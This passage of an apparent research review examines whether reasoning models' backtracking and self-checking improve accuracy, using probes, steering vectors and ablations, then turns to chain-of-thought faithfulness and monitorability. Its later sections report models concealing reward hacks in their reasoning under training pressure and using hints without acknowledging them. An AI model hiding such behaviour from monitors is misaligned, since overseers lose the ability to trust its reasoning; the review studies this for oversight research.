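That last comparison is misleading because it mixes tasks. More than four fifths of the answers with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The comparisons within each task are more informative, especially when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also control for the individual problem:

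| Model and task | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Raw difference | Difference after controlling for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 points | +3.3 points (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 points | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 points | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |

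Controlling for the problem and the sampling temperature removes more than half of the gap in mathematics, and almost four fifths of it for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the apparent harm therefore came from the mix of problems. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because, among answers to the same problem, a shift is more likely in one that has already gone wrong, and this control cannot correct for that. The researchers call shifts "generally harmful to accuracy", but their regressions show only an association.

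The set-up also left little room for a change of approach to help, since the mathematics prompt allowed at most 750 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, tested for comparison, solved only about half of 500 MATH problems, far fewer than Kou and colleagues measured for a much smaller model distilled from it. The detailed results report shifts in about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but the main text gives 0.25% or less. The researchers' own training runs raised mathematics accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so they provide little evidence about models that improve by 40 points or more.

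### A strict definition of an "aha moment"

DeepSeek-AI used "aha moment" for a striking passage in one trace. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro define the term much more narrowly, for a particular problem and checkpoint. All earlier checkpoints must almost always have failed the problem, and their traces must rarely have contained a shift. The current checkpoint's answers must be more accurate when the trace contains a shift than they are overall.

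Their detector found such events in 1.79% of samples across the three tasks. This figure is low partly because the definition excludes every problem the model could already solve some of the time, and the formula predicts the largest gains from checking on those problems. The definition also requires at least one shift among a checkpoint's eight answers. If the shifts in Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics answers were spread evenly, about four in five sets of eight answers would contain no shift and could not qualify.

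The result is good evidence against the idea that these models suddenly learned to solve problems by dramatically changing their approach, but much weaker evidence about routine checking.

### Telling a model to think again

A researcher can also decide when the model reconsiders, so that whether it does so doesn't depend on whether its first attempt went wrong. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let a model answer, then queried it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The table shows their results on mathematics, with the last two columns calculated from their counts of answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

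| Model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. It still gained 8.4 points because two thirds of its first answers were wrong. With the same two rates, a model whose first answers were 80% correct would lose about 14 points. Qwen2.5-7B kept a larger share of its right answers, although its result comes from a smaller subset of the traces. Llama-3.1-8B would have scored higher without changing its answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction added less than half a point on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

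Every answer received the same instruction, so neither the difficulty of the problems nor the model's choice of when to reconsider can explain these differences. However, all the instructions the researchers compared asked the model to reconsider, so the results don't separate the effect of asking it to look for a mistake from the effect of a second round of reasoning.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also report that reconsidering helps most when the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, with three different instructions. This comparison controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right.

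The pattern did not hold for the larger models. Entropy had no clear effect for Qwen2.5-7B, and for Llama-3.1-8B higher entropy was associated with fewer correct second answers. The shifts that Qwen2.5-1.5B made on its own also did not become reliably helpful when it was uncertain. In the most uncertain fifth of its mathematics traces, answers with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one, but the difference was not significant after controlling for the problem.

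### Comparing the first answer with the last

Another way to control for differences between problems is to compare the first and final answers within each trace. *First Try Matters* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) did this for reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that reflection after a first answer mostly confirmed it. Reflection that seldom changes the answer can't improve accuracy much, though it may do little harm beyond using extra tokens.

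Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison for eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles. They chose rebuses because solvers often have to reinterpret a clue. In a small pilot, substantive changes of interpretation averaged about 0.53 per rebus, 0.32 per AIME problem and 0.03 per MATH problem.

Every model was more accurate at the end of its traces than at its first preferred answer, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. The table shows four of them:

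| Model | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 of 101 | 6 of 101 | +8.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 216 | 2 of 37 | +4.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 18 of 153 | 9 of 169 | +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 100 | 3 of 73 | +0.6 points |

The eleven models together produced 2,304 traces with a usable first and last answer. The models corrected 7.4% of their wrong first answers and replaced 4.4% of their right ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 3.6 points. In about 94% of the traces, the first and final answers were either both right or both wrong. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, but the changes that did occur were more often for the better. Four models had gains that were individually statistically significant, without correcting for the number of tests.

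The comparison has limitations. A first preferred answer may be a tentative guess that the model would never have submitted. Many traces don't contain a first preferred answer, and those that do can be unrepresentative. Doubao 2.1 Pro's final answers, for example, were correct in 86.4% of the traces in this comparison but only 41.2% of all 400 puzzles. The team ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 with their built-in reasoning switched off, so these models' traces show reasoning that the prompt asked for. The results may not apply to the longer reasoning that these models can produce.

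### Better ideas that models find and drop

A change of course can improve a solution even while the answer is still wrong. To measure this, Guo and colleagues scored the reasoning before and after each substantive change. The score averages three parts, each between 0 and 1: whether the preferred answer is right, how much of the necessary evidence the model has found, and how well the evidence supports the answer.

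In the "Maine" puzzle, Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered phrases such as "man-in-the-moon". This attempt scored 0, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.33, because the model had identified the letters but only loosely connected them to its answer. It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and spelled out M, A, "in" and E. The new answer was correct, accounted for all the evidence and scored 1.

The scoring also counts improvements that a model finds but leaves out of its final answer. These ranged from 7.7% of discovered improvements for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% for Doubao 2.1 Pro, which dropped 653 of 1,084. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the traces that explicitly mentioned a conflict contained no successful revision afterwards.

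These failures occur after the check has worked, and the simple formula does not account for them because it treats every flag as leading to a full retry. They suggest that some models could gain more from keeping what they find than from checking more often.

The scores depend on language-model annotators, and two of these, Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, were also tested. On 50 traces, the two agreed moderately well on which passages were substantive changes (an F1 score of 76.7%, where 100% is perfect agreement). The scoring rules matched human judgments of effective revisions better than simple reflective phrases did (F1 scores of 80.3% versus 65.3%).

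### Blocking the words

Researchers can also stop a model from writing revision markers and see whether it does worse on the same problems. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked words such as "wait" and "hmm" while reasoning models were answering. The traces became considerably shorter, with little loss of accuracy.

Like the instruction to think again, this design removes the confound with difficulty, because the problems stay the same and the researchers decide which answers to change. It shows that the models did not need these words to reach most of their answers, but a model can still check its work in other words. To test whether backtracking itself matters, researchers have to block the behaviour, for example by removing the network's internal signal for it.

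## What probes and interventions inside the network show

Some researchers look for checking and backtracking inside the network instead of in the text. For each token, every layer of a transformer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model is about to backtrack. Researchers can also add another list of numbers, called a steering vector or direction, to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Ablation means switching off part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero.

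A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) shows this difference in a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves on a board. In 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, the researchers replaced the activations for one board with those for the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same change at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Steering along a middle-layer direction that represented turns in the game also didn't change the model's move, so the model didn't seem to compute its move from that direction.

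Interventions are therefore stronger evidence than probes, but they need controls, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any behaviour.

### A direction that makes only the trained model backtrack

A model's activations can help predict a backtrack before the model writes it. In *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, probes predicted backtracking better than features of the text did. The best probe caught 47% of backtracks while giving false alarms on 5% of the passages where the model didn't backtrack. The model backtracked in only 3–10% of passages. If it backtracked in 5% of them, about one alarm in three would be correct.

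Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether such a signal already exists in a base model. They used Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek-AI made by fine-tuning that base model on DeepSeek-R1's traces. GPT-4o marked where the fine-tuned model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers ran the base model over the same text and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average for the traces as a whole to get a steering vector.

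Adding this vector to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations produced no backtracking. A vector computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations gave the same two results and pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction).

Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, but the vector had a much larger effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. The vector doesn't raise the probability of "wait" directly, so it must work through the later layers. The simplest explanation is that the base model already represents something that tends to come before a backtrack, and fine-tuning taught the later layers to respond to it.

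It is unclear what this direction represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues tested whether it represents uncertainty, but report in an Alignment Forum post that the results were inconclusive. The direction is also active in much of the text where the model doesn't backtrack, and some backtracks occur without it, so they regard it as one of several signals.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model learned to backtrack by copying another model's traces. *Backtracking is Decorative* reaches a similar conclusion about models trained by reinforcement learning. It divides the mechanism in one such model into four parts: a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning is on the right track, a gate that combines the two, and a part that produces "wait" or a similar word. The base model already had all of these except the gate.

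The gate could explain why Ward and colleagues' vector did nothing in the base model. In *Backtracking is Decorative*, only interventions along many directions at once recovered the gate's effect. A single vector may therefore be able to trigger a gate that training has already built, but not replace a missing one. However, the two papers study different models, and the detailed evidence about the mechanism comes from only one of them.

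### Reflective states in a pretrained model

The text a base model is given can also lead it to reflect. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, another model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On 500 MATH problems, the base model reflected in about 0.6% of its answers. When it was given the fine-tuned model's traces, each cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected at that point in 18.6% of cases.

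This shows that the pretrained model can continue a trace with a reflection. But a long trace from the fine-tuned model often contains several earlier uses of "wait", and a pretrained model is trained to continue the patterns in its input. Part of the increase may therefore come from imitating the trace's style. Removing earlier reflections from the traces would help test this.

Zhu and colleagues also compared activations just before a reflection with activations at the same kinds of tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups formed separate clusters for both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. This is weaker evidence than a probe tested on new traces, because the method used to reduce the activations to two dimensions can exaggerate the separation. The traces also came from the fine-tuned model, so the pretrained model's clusters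 may only show that it represents two kinds of input text differently.

The researchers then turned the difference between the groups into a steering vector v and changed the activations h according to

h′ = h + αv⟨h, v⟩

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations already point along v. A positive α strengthens that component, and a negative α weakens it. With a positive α, the accuracy of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH problems rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers became about twice as long.

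This differs from Ward and colleagues' result with Llama, where steering the base model did not make it backtrack. The difference may be due to the models, since Qwen also checked its work more readily than Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. But Zhu and colleagues report the steered Qwen models' accuracy and response length, not how often they reflected, so the vector may have improved their answers in another way. Other researchers also measured a higher starting accuracy, about 64%, for the same model on these problems with a different prompt, so some of the gain may come from compensating for an unsuitable prompt.

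The two small models also may not be a true before-and-after pair. Zhu and colleagues say the fine-tuned model started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) lists the mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

### Steering a base model toward its trained version

Venhoff and colleagues provide more direct evidence about reinforcement learning because they compare models trained with it to models trained on reasoning traces. They studied nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model. Four of the reasoning models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family and were trained by zero-RL. Another four learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the last, QwQ-32B, learned from example traces and then by reinforcement learning.

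The researchers sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations using only a few features at a time. They then trained one steering vector per category, so that adding it to the base model's activations would make the base model more likely to choose the token the reasoning model would choose at that point.

To test the vectors, the researchers had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. When both models predicted the same next token, the researchers changed nothing. When the predictions differed, they used the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and added the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model still chose the token, so it had to carry out the step itself, while the reasoning model determined when to use that kind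 of step.

Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. On 500 MATH problems, their accuracy was:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's own accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
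| QwQ-32B | Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four zero-RL models and about 8% for the four models fine-tuned on traces. The paper gives 11% for the fine-tuned models, which matches its detailed results only if QwQ-32B is included. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations that the base model can already perform, while fine-tuning on another model's traces also adds or changes operations.

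The controls support the first half of this claim. The researchers ran them on the zero-RL pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two tests. When they chose the category at random, only 20–28% remained. When they replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same size, the steered model did worse than the unsteered base model. A few vectors applied to 5–12% of the tokens can also store few answers to particular problems.

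But the researchers trained the vectors, and a small network that sets how strongly to apply them, to reproduce the reasoning model's choices. This training may have put some of the reasoning model's knowledge into the vectors, so they may not reflect only what was already in the base model. Results also varied between models around the 76% average. On the two harder tests, steering closed 83–107% of the gap for the two smallest zero-RL models but only 49–60% for the two largest. About half of the larger models' improvement on these tests therefore remains unexplained, and some of it could involve new operations.

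Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning, since a steering vector could close that part just by making the base model finish its answers properly. The result is also weak evidence about backtracking in particular, since Kou and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B hardly ever writes "wait". The model may check its work in other words, but an improvement in accuracy doesn't show which kinds of step produced it.

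The second half of the claim is less certain. The low figures for fine-tuned models could mean that the models learned new operations, or that this method failed to find suitable vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The fine-tuned models' own scores are surprisingly high. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 93.4% on the MATH problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but Zhu and colleagues measured 84.1% with much longer answers. Using the lower score would raise the share of the gap closed only from about 6% to 9%, which wouldn't change the conclusion for this model.

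*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) also suggests that a few decisions account for much of the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model took over from the base model for selected tokens. Tokens that plan the next step made up 1.9% of the base model's classified text but 33.3% of the tokens the reasoning model took over. In one example, the reasoning model inserted a short check of an ambiguous sentence in the problem, and the base model then did the arithmetic. However, the reasoning model wrote these tokens itself, so it may have supplied ideas the base model lacked as well as better timing.

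### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

If reinforcement learning mostly reuses what is already in the network, one might expect it to change the weights relatively little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, depending on the model (86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

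The researchers use "reinforcement learning" broadly, as several of their models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of from answers that could be checked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most relevant case here because it is a zero-RL model, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network rather than concentrated in a few layers or in a reasoning module. The exception was the weights that rescale each layer's activations, which hardly changed. In the models tested, the changes used more than 99% of the directions available to them.

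In two experiments, the team repeated the training but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models were nearly identical to those from the first training and at least as accurate. One of them, trained with rewards for mathematics and programming problems, scored 72.2% on MATH, compared with 69.8% when every weight could change. Training therefore didn't need to change the other weights, but the model may still need them, since they take part in every computation.

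In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the 14% of weights that changed amount to about 94 billion, which is enough to produce a great deal of new behaviour. A small change can also have a large effect if it connects two parts of the network that previously did not interact.

Some of the "unchanged" weights may have changed by amounts too small to count. The researchers treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models were stored in a low-precision format. Near 0.01, for example, the values this format can represent are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding hides much smaller changes.

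The pattern also appears without reinforcement learning. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on correct answers it had written, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7% when they trained other models on preference data unlike those models' own output. They conclude that the main cause is training on text that the model already finds likely. In zero-RL, the model always trains on its own recent answers, so the result fits the view that this training builds on existing behaviour. But it can't show whether a particular behaviour, such as checking an answer, existed before training.

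### How one trained model checks its answers

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model checks its own answers. It is one of the few studies that look inside a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the game Countdown with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method. Gandhi and colleagues had used the same kind of model and the same game.

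After training, the model always wrote its attempts in the same format. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, for instance, it wrote "(not 28)" after 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The researchers could therefore examine the activations at the exact point where the model accepted or rejected an attempt.

Researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model's attempt was correct. After the first few layers, its accuracy was usually above 90%. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one, so the direction also affects the model's verdict.

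Next, they looked for the parts of the network that write this information into the activations. In the later layers, they found neurons whose output pointed along the probe's direction and made words such as "success", "correct" or "failed" more likely. Switching off the neurons for success made the model less certain, but "this" was still the most likely next word on average after a correct attempt, so these neurons are only part of the explanation.

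Lee and colleagues then worked forward from the target number in the prompt. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found that 33 of the model's 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number when an attempt was correct. Most of these heads were in the first half of the network.

To narrow down the heads, the team calculated how strongly each one's output would activate the neurons for success. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time until the model could no longer recognise a correct answer, which took only three heads, all in layer 17. On 300 puzzles that the model had solved before, switching off these heads made it reject its correct solutions almost every time and keep searching. The activity of the neurons for success also dropped sharply, often to about zero.

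These results suggest that the model writes the result of an attempt, the attention heads compare it with the target, and a match activates neurons in later layers that make "this works" more likely. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and other ways of scoring the heads led to other small sets that also disabled the check.

The model had found a correct solution in all 300 puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads are needed to recognise a wrong answer. A model that always wrote "not" would produce the same result.

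The base model seems to use a similar mechanism. Given five worked examples in the trained model's format, it could do the same task. Switching off the 33 heads disrupted its checks almost every time, though it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Switching off only the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This is plausible, but they selected the three heads using the trained model, so those heads would probably matter less in another model anyway.

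In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model fine-tuned on traces, the researchers needed to switch off 351 of 1,920 attention heads. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then recovered, for example by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." A model with broader training may have several ways to check the same result. Most problems also don't include the number the answer must match, so the model usually has to check its answer using other knowledge.

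### Confidence and repeated answers

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what models do after proposing an answer to a more ordinary problem. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models, including one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of the traces, the model never proposed more than one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping.

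The researchers suspected that a model continues reasoning when its confidence in an answer is low. To measure that confidence, they interrupted the trace after each proposed answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings and used the result as a steering vector.

Adding this vector after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a next word such as "wait" or "but" by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Applying the vector continuously from the middle of a trace led the models to propose about four fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

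This is good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence influences whether these models stop. The signal is probably not the whole explanation, since the ratings were only weakly related to whether the model stopped (a rank correlation of 0.15). A vector computed from the difference between final and earlier proposals also changed the probability of backtracking but had much less effect on the ratings.

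The network may contain the answer before the trace reaches it. Cheng and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that probes can decode an answer, or predict whether it will be right, before the trace ends. Software can use such a probe to stop the model early. If accuracy stays the same, the rest of the trace wasn't needed for those answers. But even if a probe can predict that an answer is correct, the model may not use the same information to decide whether to check it.

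### Removing the signal for backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative* tests most directly whether backtracking helps. The study removed the internal signal that drives backtracking in models trained by reinforcement learning, and the models backtracked about half as often. Their accuracy didn't change in any of the several model families tested, on either mathematical or other problems. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

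This intervention goes further than blocking "wait" because it acts on the decision to backtrack before the model writes the word. But the models still backtracked about half as often as before, and the remaining backtracks may include the most useful ones.

A small benefit would also be easy to miss. The reasoning models in Guo and colleagues' rebus experiment gained 3.6 points between their first and final answers. If backtracking raised accuracy by that much and every backtrack helped equally, halving the number of backtracks would lower accuracy by 1.8 points. In a test of 500 problems, each answered once before and once after the intervention, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points if accuracy is about 80% and the two sets of answers are independent. Using the same problems makes the comparison more precise, but ruling out a 1.8-point loss would still take a large test.

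Zhu and colleagues weakened reflection in two models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On each of three tests, both models' answers became 11–32% shorter and their accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Strengthening reflection raised the smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 84.1% to 87.4% but doubled the length of its answers. Adding "wait" to make the same model continue produced even longer answers and a smaller gain, to 85.5%. These results suggest that reflection has some value beyond the extra length, at least in these models.

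Problem difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. With the check from the earlier worked example, halving the number of checks would lower accuracy by about 6 points if the model's first answers are right half the time, but by only about 1 point if they are right 95% of the time. It would have no effect on problems the model can never solve. A test of mostly very easy and very hard problems could therefore show no change in accuracy, even if backtracking helps on the problems in between.

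An average over all backtracks can also hide differences within a trace. Venhoff and colleagues cite *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that individual sentences in a trace have distinct functions. In most of Cheng and colleagues' traces, the model only returned to the answer it had already given, so removing the repetitions could hardly affect accuracy. But their count starts at the first proposed answer, so it leaves out mistakes the model corrected before then.

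Some tasks also depend on checking much more than others. Without a working check, Lee and colleagues' Countdown model passed over correct solutions and kept trying new combinations, because the check determined when it stopped.

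## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was produced

Probes and ablations require access to the network's weights and a lot of work for each behaviour. Most people who want to know how a model reached an answer can only read what it wrote. How much they can learn from the text depends on three separate properties. The text is necessary if the model would do worse without it. It is faithful to the extent that it states the considerations that produced the answer. The model is monitorable to the extent that an observer can predict properties of its behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint, from what it writes and does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes monitorability as weaker than complete faithfulness, because the text can leave out causes and still contain evidence that helps an observer.

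### The same answer with three different traces

Suppose a model must choose among four answers to 17 × 24 − 39, and the prompt includes a note that a professor favours C, which is 369. The model chooses C.

The model might do the multiplication in fragments that no reader can understand, and choose the wrong answer if a researcher erases them. It then needs the text to answer correctly, but a reader can't find its reasons there or tell whether the note affected the answer.

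Or the model might choose C because of the note, without needing to write any reasoning. It might still write, truthfully, that it is following the professor, but in a language that its monitor (the person or program reading the trace) doesn't know. This text is faithful, but the model didn't need it to reach the answer, and this monitor can't learn anything from it. A monitor that knows the language could, so monitorability depends on the observer as well as the model.

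Finally, the model might follow the note but write "The note is irrelevant. 17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 39 = 369." The arithmetic is right, but it isn't why the model chose C. If the monitor has learned that this model calls a note irrelevant only when it is about to follow that note, it can still predict the behaviour from the false first sentence.

Many of the experiments described so far test whether a model needs its written reasoning. When He and colleagues erased traces, accuracy fell sharply, while *Reasoning Theater* and *Backtracking is Decorative* suggest that models can do without parts of their text. None of these results shows whether the text gives the real reasons for the answer.

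### What a reward for the answer leaves open

Rewarding correct answers favours text that helps produce them, such as the 408 in the example above. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, and gives that as a reason to expect chains of thought to be informative.

Two traces that lead to a correct answer equally often earn the same reward on average, even if only one of them accurately describes how the answer was produced. Suppose twelve of sixteen sampled answers follow a correct note, and only three of those twelve mention it. The other four answers ignore the note and are wrong. Under GRPO, each of the twelve correct answers has an advantage of about +0.58, whether or not it mentions the note. Training therefore makes the model follow the note more often, but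 the share of those answers that mention it stays at about one in four.

Anwar and colleagues make the same point in terms of transfer learning, where a network reuses what it learned for one task on another. Training shapes the trace to help produce a rewarded output, and a monitor then uses the trace to predict some property of that output. This works if the two tasks happen to need the same information.

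Rewarding the reasoning text itself can make it less faithful. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same throughout. The pressure is therefore a likely cause, although it was tested in only one small run. A reward based only on the answer at least doesn't penalise the model for what it admits in the trace.

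### Results on models from 2025

Three studies from 2025 tested these claims on the reasoning models of that year, which newer models have since replaced.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested faithfulness by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. They corrected the results for switches expected by chance. The six kinds of hint included a user's stated opinion and an answer in the question's metadata.

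On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also measured faithfulness during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. Early in training, faithfulness rose by 63% in relative terms on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at about 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The early rise suggests that learning to reason in the text also makes the text somewhat more faithful. The plateau would be expected if the reward reinforces useful text but has no effect on the rest.

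In further experiments, models were rewarded for using the hints, even when the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to use them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the training environments their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore increase the use of hints without a matching increase in how often the reasoning mentions them, as in the example of the sixteen answers.

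These tests use hints, whose influence is particularly easy to leave out of written reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing any steps, and it might have learned not to admit using many of the hints tested. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still work through its algebra in writing, so a disclosure rate of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of its reasoning is false.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The paper gives preliminary evidence that a bias towards "yes" or "no" is the cause. If so, the bias determines the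 answer before the model writes its argument.

| Model | Rate of contradictory answers with supporting arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful here and mostly unfaithful in the hint tests, but the two studies calculate their rates over different sets of cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, most of which a capable model can answer correctly. The low rate of unfaithfulness here shows that this bias seldom decides the model's answers, but not that the model would report the bias when it did.

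Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined whether people and other models could read the traces of 14 reasoning models. Outcome-based reinforcement learning often made traces hard to follow, except in Claude models, although the final answers remained perfectly readable. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%. The unreadable text therefore seems necessary to the models' answers, but it explains little about how they were produced.

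It is unclear how much the model needed the illegible parts. Cutting them out leaves a broken text unlike anything the model would write, which could itself lower accuracy. When Jose sampled several answers to the same question, the less legible traces succeeded about as often as the others. Some of the odd text may therefore be a by-product of training that does not help the model reach its answer.

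### Hard problems and longer traces

Defenders of reading traces reply that hint tests are too easy. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and the theorems on chain of thought support this for long serial computations. If planning something harmful also takes many dependent steps, some of that planning should appear in the text, where a monitor may see it.

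The argument gives stronger support to the claim that models need to write out their reasoning on hard problems than to the claim that people can read it. Jose found that traces became less legible on harder questions, and in Chen and colleagues' tests both models were less faithful on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. The second result is only a partial objection, because a hint is easy to follow however hard the question is. The argument implies that a model will write down the steps it can't do otherwise, and it can follow a hint without writing that down.

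Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a broader test in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). According to OpenAI's summary, they built 13 evaluations of three types:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect from the trace why the behaviour changed.
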